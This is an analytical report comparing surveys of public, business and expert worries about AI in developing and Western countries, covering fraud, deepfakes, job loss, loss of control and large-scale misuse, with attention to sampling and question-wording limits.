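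Average concern across the 13 risks was almost the same in advanced economies (79 percent) and emerging ones (78 percent). The World Bank classifies seven of the 17 "emerging" economies as high-income, so the emerging-economy average is a poor guide to developing countries as a group.

Either hacking or the loss of human contact was the top worry in almost every country, including India, Brazil, Mexico and the Western countries surveyed. The exceptions were China, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, where job loss came first or tied for first. Misinformation was not the sole top worry in any country. In all 47 countries, either bias or environmental damage came last.

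Fraud might have ranked higher if it had been on the list. People who fear that a scammer will empty their account could have expressed this under hacking, harmful use or both. Hacking also includes attacks on power grids, a form of large-scale misuse.

The study's design may also have lowered worry about false information. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. If the four groups were equal in size, half of the respondents were rating the danger of misinformation from AI used in healthcare or in hiring and promotion, and few of them would have been thinking of fake election videos.

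### The order of eight risks in the Google survey

Ipsos asked respondents to Google's survey to score eight concerns from 1 (not at all concerning) to 10 (extremely concerning). The table ranks the concerns by average score within each country, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Concern | India | Nigeria | South Africa | Brazil | Mexico | Argentina | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
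| Bad actors using AI for harmful or illegal acts | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Scams, deepfakes and false information | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job losses and heavier demands on workers | 3= | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5= | 4 | 5 |
| Weaker thinking and writing skills | 3= | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Harm to creativity and artists' incomes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5= | 3 | 6 |
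| Bias in medical and other data | 7 | 7= | 7 | 7= | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Errors or bias in accessibility tools | 8 | 7= | 8 | 7= | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| *Average score for scams, deepfakes and false information* | 6.61 | 6.52 | 7.16 | 6.95 | 7.25 | 7.09 | 8.09 | 7.92 | 7.62 |

Scams, deepfakes and false information were among the top three concerns in eight of the ten Western samples, all but France (fourth) and Ireland (sixth). Of the six developing countries in the survey, only Mexico and Argentina ranked them in the top three.

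The sixth-place ranking in India means little, because only 0.19 points separate the first concern from the sixth. Indian scores vary so much from person to person that, in a sample of 1,000, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.2 points between two concerns. The gap between first and sixth is 0.41 points in South Africa and 0.74 in Nigeria, so the low rankings there probably reflect respondents' views.

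Worry about scams, deepfakes and false information is lower in all six developing countries than in the United States, Britain or Germany. Some of this gap may come from response style or general optimism about AI, which would lower the scores for every concern. In Germany, this worry scores 0.50 points above the country's own average across the eight concerns, compared with 0.36 above in the United States and 0.24 above in Britain. It is about 0.2 above average in Argentina and Mexico, almost exactly average in Brazil, slightly below in India and South Africa, and 0.18 below in Nigeria.

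Nigerian respondents were also divided, which the average doesn't show. While 26 percent gave this concern the maximum score of 10, 13 percent gave it a 1, a larger share than for any other concern on the list. In the United States, 43 percent gave it a 10 and only 2 percent a 1.

The concern about "bad actors" complicates the result because it could cover both phone scammers and terrorists. If it counts as everyday misuse, then everyday misuse ranks first in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, but also in the United States, Canada, France and Germany. That makes the Latin American ranking look more like the Western one.

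Before rating their concerns, respondents to Google's survey also rated how promising they found eight uses of AI, including preventing scams, fraud and cyberattacks. Nigerians gave this use 7.69 out of 10 and Americans 5.73. Nigerians rated all eight uses highly, and this one slightly below their average for the list, so their score probably reflects general optimism more than particular trust in AI to stop fraud. It is therefore weak evidence that such trust makes Nigerians worry less about AI scams.

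### Whom these rankings describe

The KPMG and Google surveys both reached people who use AI far more than others in their countries. In KPMG's samples, 92 percent of both Nigerians and Indians used AI at least every few months. In Google's, 88 percent of Nigerians had used an AI tool in the past year, whereas about a third of the Nigerians Pew interviewed at home had never heard of AI.

For Google's survey, Ipsos recruited Americans from a panel it builds by random selection. In the other countries it used online panels and river sampling, which means inviting people to take a survey while they browse the internet. Differences between the United States and other countries may therefore partly reflect how respondents were recruited. Comparisons among the other countries, such as Nigeria and Germany, don't have this problem.

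Including people without internet access might change the ranking. A market trader with a basic phone and a mobile-money account can lose money to a cloned voice but may never see a deepfake on social media. If many people are in that position, fraud could rank higher, and fake videos lower, in the whole population than among internet users. A survey that combines fraud and fake videos in one item would not show either difference.

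Neither survey covers Kenya or Indonesia. *What worries people about AI* (Wanyoike, 2026), an infographic in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, gives global figures rather than Kenyan ones and doesn't describe the people surveyed. It lists six worries, none of them fraud: unreliability (26.7 percent), jobs and the economy (22.3), loss of autonomy (21.9), declining mental skills (16.3), misinformation (13.6) and surveillance (13.1). The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so people could evidently name several worries.

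Some Indian figures have similar problems. For its latest AI Monitor report on India, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the top class of a scheme that sorts households by education and possessions. Their worries may differ from those of poorer Indians who receive the same scam calls. In an earlier release on India, Ipsos (2025) gives 62 percent for disinformation campaigns in a list that also includes advertising and search results. This is probably the share of people who expect AI to be used for disinformation, so it should not be quoted as the share who are worried.

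### Fraud and sexual abuse as separate worries

Microsoft's yearly online-safety survey is the most useful source for separating the three fears. According to Microsoft's *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025), 73 percent of respondents across all countries worried about generative AI being used for scams, 73 percent about sexual or online abuse, and 72 percent about deepfakes. Business Today's *Safer Internet Day* (2025) gives the Indian results from the same survey:

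- online abuse, 76 percent
- deepfakes, 74 percent
- scams, 73 percent
- AI hallucinations, 70 percent

India's figure for worry about scams matched the overall figure. Its figures for deepfakes and abuse were two or three points higher, which is too little to show a real difference. Abuse ranked first in India and tied with scams for first overall, but the gaps are so small that the order is uncertain too.

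IT-Online reports results from the next round that appear to be for South Africa. Scams ranked first at 81 percent, followed by sexual or online abuse at 79 percent and data privacy at 75 percent. South Africans may therefore be more worried about AI fraud than people elsewhere, but the 73 percent figure is from the year before, and worry may have risen everywhere since then.

This result differs sharply from Google's, where South Africans ranked scams, deepfakes and false information sixth. The surveys' contexts probably explain much of the difference. Microsoft's survey is about online safety, so its respondents have dangers such as fraud and harassment in mind when they reach the questions on AI. Google's respondents had answered many questions about work, education and medicine. Microsoft's sample also includes teenagers aged 13 to 17, who have less reason than adults to worry about jobs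 and perhaps more to worry about abuse.

Even Microsoft's survey does not separately measure the fear of appearing in fake sexual images. A fake nude image falls under both "sexual or online abuse", which also covers repeated insults, and "deepfakes", which also covers a forged speech by a president. Women and men may well rank these harms differently, but the combined categories make that hard to see.

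### False information and elections

KPMG asked all its respondents further questions about AI-generated misinformation. Its country summaries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), give results that can be compared with the figures for all 47 countries. The table shows the percentages who agreed.

| | Unsure whether to trust online content, because AI may have made it | Concerned that AI content or bots are manipulating elections | Want laws and action against AI misinformation |
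|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| India | 71 | 64 | 87 |
| Nigeria | 61 | 49 | 88 |
| United States | 72 | 52 | 85 |
| All 47 countries | 70 | 64 | Almost 90 |

Worry about elections varies widely between countries, but not by income. KPMG found more worry in Mexico than in India, and slightly less in Nigeria than in the United States. Doubt about online content is nearly the same in India, Mexico and the United States.

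The date of the last election does not explain the pattern. KPMG's interviews began in November 2024, the month Americans elected a president, yet Americans were less worried than Indians or Mexicans, who had voted earlier that year. Trust in the people who run elections may matter more, because in countries where many voters already suspect rigging, they can imagine AI as another way to do it.

The demand for action hardly varies among the four publics. In Nigeria, 88 percent wanted laws and action against AI misinformation, although 49 percent were concerned about AI in elections. KPMG found that the corresponding figures in the United States were 85 percent and 52 percent. Proposals to fight misinformation are easy to agree with when the question mentions no drawbacks, such as the power they would give officials to remove criticism. A government that looked only at the last column would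 miss a 23-point difference in how worried the four publics are about elections.

KPMG asked these questions separately from its list of 13 AI risks, so the answers don't show where election fakes would rank among those risks. The list has a single item for all false information, including deepfakes and political falsehoods.

### Worry and exposure

KPMG's results do not fit well with the idea that exposure to AI harms makes people more worried. On average, 46 percent of people in emerging economies said they had experienced or observed the listed harms, compared with 40 percent in advanced ones, but average concern was almost identical. Reported exposure was 54 percent in India, 43 percent in Nigeria and 39 percent in the United States.

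The contrast is sharper for hacking and malware. India ranked second among the 47 countries for experience of AI-related cybersecurity problems but 33rd for worry about them. China ranked in the top ten for experience and last for worry. Portugal ranked first for worry but in the lower half for experience.

People in the emerging-economy samples also used AI more, with 80 percent using it at least every few months compared with 58 percent in advanced economies. This gave them more chances to see something go wrong, but they may also have seen more benefits, which could keep their worry down. "Observed" can include reading about a hack in the news, so the answers don't show how many people were victims.

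People's reports of encountering deepfakes are especially unreliable, because someone fooled by a fake doesn't know it. When Microsoft showed its respondents images and asked which were AI-generated, they identified only 38 percent correctly. Anyone who did that badly in daily life would miss many fakes and mistake some genuine pictures for AI-generated ones.

Documented cases are firmer evidence that fakes circulate, but they don't show how many people believe them. During India's general election in April 2024, Reuters reported on fake videos in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Shortly before Nigeria's presidential election in February 2023, an audio clip spread in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Nigerian fact-checkers concluded that it had been manipulated. Even so, less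 than two years later, only about half of KPMG's Nigerian respondents were concerned about AI in elections.

Losses to fraud are harder to compare. Victims often keep quiet, as Bengio and colleagues note, and police or bank figures rarely record whether the scammer used AI. Mobile payments, which are common in Kenya and India, make fraud easier because a transfer takes seconds and may be hard to reverse. But they leave people more exposed to every kind of phone scam, including those that need no AI.

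### Fear of AI or fear of fraud

People who say they worry about AI scams may be worried about scams in general. A woman in Johannesburg who has received three fraudulent calls this month will probably say she worries about scams whether or not the question mentions AI, and she can't tell whether software produced the voices she heard.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. In Microsoft's *Global Online Safety Survey 2025* (2025), 81 percent of South Africans had encountered an online risk in the past year, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 66 percent overall and 56 percent in France and Denmark. South Africans' high level of worry about AI scams in the next round could reflect that wider experience. Microsoft's *Building a safer digital future, together* (2026) reports that 91 percent of respondents across 15 countries in that round worried about harms from AI. A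 share that high leaves little room for worry to differ between people who have thought about AI and people who dislike the internet in general.

A general fear of fraud and false news explains less of the Google results. That fear should push those harms up any list that includes them, yet South African and Nigerian respondents put the loss of thinking skills first, a worry that makes little sense without AI, and ranked scams, deepfakes and false information five places lower. KPMG also asked specifically about doubting online content because it may be AI-generated.

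Pollsters could test this by asking a random half of a sample about "scams" and the other half about "scams that use AI". If the two halves gave the same answers, the AI question would be measuring fear of fraud in general. That fear would support stricter checks by banks and phone companies at least as much as new rules for AI developers.

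## Worry about loss of control and large-scale misuse

Neither KPMG's list of AI risks nor Google's included loss of control, and their items on harmful use don't separate large-scale misuse from phone scams. There is therefore much less evidence on these two dangers than on job loss, and much of it comes from the United States.

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online database of polls, lists 161 questions from 37 countries about people's general feelings towards AI. It lists only three questions, all from a single country, about the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

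### Public First's survey of 15 countries

In Public First's 2026 survey, the best recent source, loss of control and large-scale misuse were among the most common fears. The survey included seven developing countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), but press reports give no figures for these fears in any of them.

A combined result can hide a large difference. Suppose each country supplied the same number of respondents, and 60 percent of people in the eight richer countries feared loss of control but only 20 percent in the seven developing ones did. The overall figure would be

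(8 × 60 + 7 × 20) / 15 = 41 percent.

That could easily make loss of control one of the most common fears. The figure would be nearly as high, at 39 percent, if the two groups swapped places.

*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss topped Americans' list of worries in the same survey. Loss of control may therefore rank higher in some of the other 14 countries than in the United States. But GZERO Media's phrase "among the most common" could mean fourth or fifth place, and the countries that worry more about loss of control could be Germany and Japan as easily as Nigeria and India.

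In other American surveys, too, loss of control is not the public's main worry. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation, job displacement and data privacy as the top concerns, with fewer people worried about threats to human civilisation. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Nationally, 64 percent feared job loss and 56 percent feared becoming mentally dependent on AI.

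LaForge's description of the fears in countries with advanced AI industries may be true of their governments and specialists, but the American public doesn't rank loss of control first. If Nigerians or Indonesians don't either, they would resemble Americans in this respect.

### The Elders' survey of five countries

An earlier survey put AI beside other global dangers. The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, campaigns on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. It commissioned a poll in August 2024 in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports these results for all five countries combined:

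| Threat | Result |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 76% call it a significant threat |
| Pandemics | 71% call them a significant threat |
| AI | 60% call it a significant threat |
| Nuclear weapons | 58% view them as a source of insecurity |

AI came below climate change and pandemics. Its place relative to nuclear weapons is less clear, because the 58 percent figure for nuclear weapons seems to come from a different question. According to the summary, respondents ranked nuclear risks above pandemics, which is inconsistent with 58 percent for nuclear weapons and 71 percent for pandemics. If nuclear weapons did rank above pandemics on the same question, AI came last of the four.

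The Elders reports a total of 10,659 respondents, but its figures for the five countries add up to 10,452. The missing 207 people are about 2 percent of the stated total, so even if they had all answered the same way, they could have moved a combined percentage by only about 2 points, which is too little to close the 11-point gap between AI and pandemics.

The summary gives neither the wording of the questions nor the AI results by country. Some limits are still possible to work out, because Americans make up about a fifth of the sample. If the combined figures count every respondent equally, and every single American called AI a significant threat, the share in the four developing countries would be

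(60 − 0.2 × 100) / 0.8 = 50 percent.

At least half of the respondents in the four developing countries called AI a significant threat. The share would be 60 / 0.8 = 75 percent if no American respondent did.

The same method shows that people in the other four countries worried more about climate change than about AI. Only 62 percent of Americans called climate change a significant threat, so the figure for the other four countries together must be about 80 percent, which is higher than the highest possible figure for AI. The range of possible figures for AI is too wide to show whether Americans worried about it more or less than the others did.

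"A significant threat" is also much broader than loss of control. A respondent could have been thinking of layoffs, which worried 81 percent of the sample. And the results predate much of the recent change in opinion. According to Dahlkamp, Americans who expected AI to make society better outnumbered those who expected it to make society worse by 5 points in Public First's 2024 survey, but by 2026 the pessimists led by 9. Comparing The Elders' figures for India or Brazil with an American poll from 2026 would mix a difference between countries with two years of change in American opinion.

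The Elders also collected results from other polls, in which 79 percent of Chinese respondents and 68 percent of French respondents thought AI development should pause. The French objected to AI's effects on work and to surveillance, so people can want a pause without fearing that machines will escape human control. These figures therefore don't on their own show that fear of advanced AI is at least as strong in China as in the West.

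### Prompted and unprompted answers

Respondents to The Elders' survey reacted to dangers that the pollster named, whereas Anthropic's interviews let people answer in their own words. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they wanted and did not want from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages.

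Analysts then sorted the answers into categories. *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, AI Scroll's summary of the study, gives 13.0 percent for malicious use and 6.7 percent for existential risk. Its figures for jobs, autonomy and other worries match those in Wanyoike's Kenyan infographic to the decimal, so the infographic, which seemed to describe the world's public, almost certainly describes Claude users.

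| Worry | Prompted: The Elders, five countries, 2024 | Unprompted: Anthropic, Claude users, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 81% worry about job losses from automation | 22.3% mention jobs and the economy |
| Deliberate attacks | 80% fear AI-driven cyberattacks | 13.0% mention malicious use |
| AI as a general danger | 60% call AI a significant threat | 6.7% mention existential risk |

As expected, every share is much lower when people have to think of the worry themselves, but the order of the worries is more informative. Job loss and cyberattacks are level when the pollster names them, but people mention jobs unprompted about 1.7 times as often as malicious use, even though malicious use is a broader category than cyberattacks and includes fraud. Existential risk has the lowest share in both columns, although its two entries measure quite different things.

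The two samples have little in common, so the comparison is only suggestive. People with a Claude account are a small, unusual group everywhere, and probably more so in Kenya than in Canada. They had also agreed to discuss AI with an AI, which people who fear the technology might refuse to do. There are no country figures for existential risk, so the interviews can't show whether Indian or Nigerian users mention it less than American users.

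People may take a danger seriously even if few of them mention it unprompted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public partly for psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to anything in their own lives. Someone who agrees that AI could end in catastrophe might still mention an unreliable chatbot when asked what bothers them. If these barriers are general features of human psychology, they should keep unprompted mentions low in both developing and rich countries.

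Technical terms can also change survey answers. In an Ipsos survey reported in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51 percent of people had confidence in AI built for a single task, such as translation or spam filtering, but confidence dropped when the terms were "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The magazine attributes the drop to dystopian images of machines beyond human control. A literal translation of "superintelligence" may not have this effect on people who have never seen the films those images come from, and may even sound positive to them.

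### What people mean by control

The respondents who told Public First about AI that "takes control" seem to mean machines acting on their own, which is closest to what specialists call loss of control.

Others mean control over their own lives. Wanyoike interprets Anthropic's "autonomy and agency" category, at 21.9 percent, as loss of human control. But someone who feels they can no longer write a letter or choose a route without an app has lost some autonomy even though no system has disobeyed anyone. The autonomy and existential risk categories together would cover at most 28.6 percent of the interviews, assuming that nobody mentioned both and that every answer about autonomy concerned machines taking over. The share who meant loss of control in the strict sense is surely much lower.

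The accounting and consulting firm EY found that control had a similar everyday meaning in its survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, four of them developing countries (Brazil, China, India and Mexico). According to EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), people's main worry about control was that AI's decisions would not reflect their own values or priorities. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. For the 16 percent who had already used AI that acts on their behalf, for example to buy products or handle banking, control could mean being able to cancel an order.

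In countries that import nearly all their AI, loss of control can also mean foreign control. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents considered it important to keep their data in their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. People trusted models from their own country most, but most Nigerians and Indonesians hardly have that option. In the EY survey, only 40 percent agreed that AI made elsewhere is as trustworthy as AI made at home.

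Distrust also depends on which foreign country makes the model. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports Public First net trust scores (trust minus distrust) of +22 for Japanese models, +16 for American ones and −8 for Chinese ones. The survey did not include people in China. Among people outside the United States, 19 percent distrusted American models, but most who distrusted them still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People often depend on things they don't trust, so this behaviour fits a worry about dependence better than a fear of dangerous machines.

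These meanings of "losing control of AI" call for different policies. A government whose citizens fear uncontrollable machines might want international safety tests. If they fear dependence on the United States or China, it might prefer local data centres and its own models, but these would not make a powerful system easier to switch off. Nobody has measured how common each meaning is in any developing country, so if a poll showed that most Kenyans fear "losing control of AI", Kenya's negotiators still would not know which of these policies to ask for.

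### Seriousness, likelihood and urgency

A person can consider a danger catastrophic and still think it unlikely or far off. Most AI surveys ask only how worried people are, which mixes these judgements. Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) is more careful. In November 2025 its pollsters questioned 11,099 members of online panels in the G7 group of large rich democracies and in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. For each of 32 dangers, people answered separate questions on

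- the overall risk to their country
- how bad the damage would be
- when, if ever, it was likely to happen or become a major risk
- whether the risk would grow in the next year
- how prepared their country was.

The published index adds the five average scores, each out of 10, and doubles the total to give a score out of 100. Very different judgements can therefore produce the same score. Suppose people give an AI catastrophe 9 for damage and 2 for nearness, and give phone fraud 4 for damage and 7 for nearness. If both get 5 on the other three questions, both have an index score of 52. Only the separate answers would show that people think the catastrophe would do far more damage than phone fraud but is much further off.

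A respondent who sees a 5 percent chance of disaster in any decade has no good answer to the question of when it is "likely" to happen, and may choose "never". Specialists who worry about loss of control often reason about a small chance of enormous harm, so the index would tend to record similar reasoning among the public as a lack of urgency.

The index lists AI as "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Between 2021 and 2025, this item rose 12 places in the ranking for the G7, which includes Japan as well as Western countries, and 5 places in the combined ranking for Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Some of the rise comes from other dangers falling. In the G7, for instance, a future pandemic dropped 18 places, and each danger it fell behind could gain a place without anyone worrying about it more. The item also covers factory robots, armed drones and chatbots, so its rise is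 weak evidence of growing worry about loss of control.

### Large-scale misuse

The most direct result on large-scale misuse in developing countries comes from The Elders' survey, in which 80 percent of respondents feared AI-driven cyberattacks. The sample included Americans, but even if all of them had this fear, so did at least 75 percent of the respondents in South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia taken together.

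What those people feared is less clear. An "AI-driven cyberattack" could mean a province-wide blackout or a stolen password, which is everyday misuse. EY found that two-thirds of people worry about hackers breaching AI systems, but this is a different danger because the AI is the target of the attack.

The Munich index allows a comparison of ranks, though its item on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI. In 2025 cyberattacks ranked first among 32 dangers in the G7 and eighth in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*. This looks like the difference in priorities that advocates describe, but people in the four countries ranked environmental dangers highest, and the index has three of them. If those take the first three places, cyberattacks can rank no higher than fourth, however much people fear them. Their rank in these countries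 has also changed too much to be a firm basis for saying what the public there cares about. Cyberattacks ranked fourth in 2024, and the Munich Security Conference shows no net change between 2021 and 2025, so they were also eighth in 2021.

None of the published cross-national results shows how many people in any developing country worry about someone using AI to make a pathogen. The Munich index includes an item on the use of biological weapons by an aggressor, but most people would probably take that to mean an enemy army or a terrorist group, with or without AI. Between 2021 and 2025, the item fell by 7 places in the G7 and by 5 in the other four countries, which are poorer, while AI companies were becoming more concerned about such weapons.

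### Widely shared, or only endorsed

People in many countries may share these worries but seldom put them first. Alternatively, they may endorse them only because the survey lists them.

The Elders' results give some support to the second reading. If 80 percent feared AI-driven cyberattacks but only 60 percent called AI a significant threat, then at least 20 percent feared the attacks without considering AI a significant threat. Some of them may have just agreed that a cyberattack sounds bad. Another 29 percent of the sample, possibly overlapping with this group, reported limited or no knowledge of AI risks. But even if all of those people called AI a significant threat, 31 percent of the sample did so while claiming to know more, so ignorance can't explain the whole result.

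Unprompted answers are harder to dismiss. Thousands of Claude users raised existential risk without seeing it on a list, and many of Public First's respondents described AI taking control, apparently in their own words. The first reading therefore seems better for loss of control, at least among people who are online, although the group that holds the worry firmly is probably much smaller than prompted figures suggest. The evidence on large-scale misuse is too weak to choose between the two readings. Neither reading gives any reason to think that these worries are weaker in developing countries than in the West, because all the evidence that could show a difference combines countries or asks about something broader.

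Knowledge of AI also complicates the comparison. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who knew more about what AI can do recognised its dangers more readily and wanted stricter regulation. Frequent users and self-described experts had views closer to those of people who knew little. An online sample in Lagos that includes many heavy users could therefore understate worry about loss of control among well-informed Nigerians, or overstate it among those who have never heard of AI.

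A country breakdown of the answers Public First has already collected would be the cheapest improvement. A new survey could go further by asking people the same questions in person in Nigeria, India and at least one Western country. It would start with an open question about AI, then show a list of dangers. The list would describe loss of control as an event, such as "AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off", and have separate items for dependence on AI and control by foreign companies. For large-scale misuse, GovAI's *Appendix B*, an older American questionnaire, is a useful model. It defines a global risk as an event that could seriously harm at least one in ten people worldwide, which would exclude smaller misuse such as stolen passwords. People would then rate each danger's damage, likelihood and timing separately, and choose the three their government should deal with first.

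The list of risks should also include an invented AI danger. Suppose 60 percent of Nigerians rate loss of control as serious and 50 percent say the same of the invented danger. Most of the worry would then come from seeing loss of control on the list. If only 10 percent rate the invented danger as serious, and many people place loss of control second or third among their priorities, the worry is real but ranks below other concerns. Asking the same questions in the United States would show whether Americans rank it higher.

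## What experts in developing countries put first

Surveys of AI experts include far fewer people from developing countries than surveys of the public do. In the most useful expert survey, experts inside and outside the West ranked AI risks in almost the same order, and both groups put loss of control near the bottom.

### The UN advisory body's poll

In May 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI polled 348 experts in 68 countries about 14 kinds of harm. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives the results by region. The organisers invited people from their own networks and, during the two-week poll, kept adding experts from regions that discussions about AI often leave out.

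Half of the respondents (175) were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Israel and Türkiye. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The UN doesn't say how many came from developing countries. The 173 people from outside the Western group are a rough upper limit, since some may come from rich countries such as Japan. Of those 173, 38 live in the Western group's countries. The respondents included 72 Americans, 16 Indians, 14 Chinese and 11 South Africans.

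Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that each harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the harms, with each harm's rank among all 14 in brackets.

| Harm | Western group | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information and impersonation | 4.28 (1) | 4.23 (4) | 4.03 (6) | 4.13 (1) |
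| Unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.06 (2) | 4.29 (2) | 4.20 (2=) | 4.02 (2) |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 (3) | 4.45 (1) | 4.43 (1) | 3.93 (4) |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 4.00 (4) | 4.12 (5) | 4.20 (2=) | 3.95 (3) |
| Discrimination | 3.79 (6) | 4.24 (3) | 4.17 (4) | 3.74 (7) |
| Harm to labour | 3.36 (12) | 3.58 (12) | 3.96 (8) | 3.37 (11) |
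| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 2.95 (14) | 3.32 (13) | 3.33 (12) | 3.31 (12) |

Ranking all 14 harms by average rating gives nearly the same order for Western experts as for the other experts, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical orders). The same four harms lead both lists, though Western experts put false information first and the others put armed conflict first.

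Experts outside the Western group were more concerned about loss of control than Western experts, at 3.28 against 2.95. They also rated the 14 harms slightly higher on average. Subtracting each group's average narrows the gap on loss of control from 0.33 to 0.20 (−0.50 against −0.70). A gap of 0.33 would rarely arise by chance between two random samples of this size, but these samples were not random, and a comparison of 14 harms is likely to produce one or two sizeable gaps anyway. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that loss of control is a specifically Western worry.

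The 18-month limit probably lowered the ratings for loss of control and job loss. An expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2035 could honestly have answered "not concerned". AI systems that act on their own have also become far more capable since May 2024, so the same experts might answer differently now.

Men and women in the poll differed more than Western and other experts did. Women rated human rights violations 0.63 points higher than men did and discrimination 0.60 higher, while the largest gap between the Western group and the rest was 0.35, for inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine. Part of the apparent regional difference may also be due to occupation, because respondents who had trained or developed AI were less concerned about most harms, and those from outside the Western group were more likely to work in government or universities than in industry.

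The clearest regional exception is harm to labour, which Latin American and Caribbean experts rated 0.60 points higher than Western experts did. However, the Latin American and Caribbean average comes from only 30 respondents and could easily be off by 0.4 points.

### Business leaders in 116 economies

The World Economic Forum surveys many more people, but it describes them as business leaders, and few are likely to specialise in AI. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it surveyed over 11,000 people, or roughly 95 per economy, between March and June 2025. From a list of 34 risks that included inflation, crime and war, they chose the five most likely to threaten their country in the next two years.

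| Country | Place of "adverse outcomes" of AI | Place of misinformation | Risk in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | – | – | Cyber insecurity |
| Kenya | 5 | – | Unemployment or lack of opportunity |
| Nigeria | – | – | Unemployment or lack of opportunity |
| Brazil | – | – | Economic downturn |
| Indonesia | 3 | – | Unemployment or lack of opportunity |
| United States | 4 | 3 | Economic downturn |
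| United Kingdom | – | 3 | Economic downturn |
| Canada | – | 3 | Economic downturn |
| Germany | 1 | – | Adverse outcomes of AI |
| France | – | – | Decline in health and well-being |

A dash means only that the risk was outside the top five, so it could have ranked sixth or last. The survey also ranks AI alongside more immediate problems, so a Nigerian executive may worry about AI as much as a German one does and still leave it out because unemployment, poor public services and crime seem more urgent.

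Across all 116 economies, AI ranked among the top five risks in 11 of nearly 70 developing countries and 3 of about 20 Western ones, which are similar proportions. It ranked first in Viet Nam and second in Ghana. Misinformation reached the top five in nine countries in each group, which is a much larger share of the Western countries.

How respondents were recruited may have affected where AI ranked, including its third place in Indonesia. The Forum credits Dynata, a company that runs online survey panels, as its partner in Indonesia, the Philippines and ten richer economies. AI reached the top five in 5 of those 12 economies, but in only 15 of the other 104.

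The UN runs a similar survey of people in government, business, civil society and universities. In its *UN Global Risk Report*, which uses data from 2024, respondents in Europe, North America, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa ranked false information higher than those elsewhere. Cybersecurity failures and AI were more prominent in Asia and North Africa, so the regions did not divide by wealth. The 2026 edition surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and found that concern about AI and the concentration of power had risen sharply. It averaged about eight respondents per country, too few to describe expert opinion in any one of them.

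### AI researchers and extreme risk

The largest surveys of AI researchers reveal little about developing countries because of how they group respondents. For example, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, compares people who took their first degrees in North America, Europe and Asia, and separately in the United States and China. A researcher who took a first degree in Nairobi or São Paulo belongs to none of these groups.

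*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also groups researchers by where they studied. The median researcher educated in Asia put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 percent, compared with 5 percent among those educated in North America or Europe. The Asian group covers rich countries such as Japan as well as China and India, and it includes anyone who studied there, even if they now work in the United States. The figures therefore don't show how many respondents work in developing countries or what those people think.

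The regional difference also depends on the question. The researchers divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in both the Asian and the North American groups. For an "extremely good" outcome, it was 15 percent in the Asian group and 10 percent in the North American group. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Asian-educated researchers worry more about extreme risk, but good evidence that they do not dismiss it.

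In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One described Chinese companies as focused on applications and making money. Several Europeans, particularly from Germany and Britain, were also sceptical, and one contrasted their outlook with Silicon Valley's. This suggests that the people who take the idea seriously are concentrated in a small part of the United States rather than spread across the West. The evidence is thin, because some of it is second-hand and the interviewer chose participants partly for their contrasting views.

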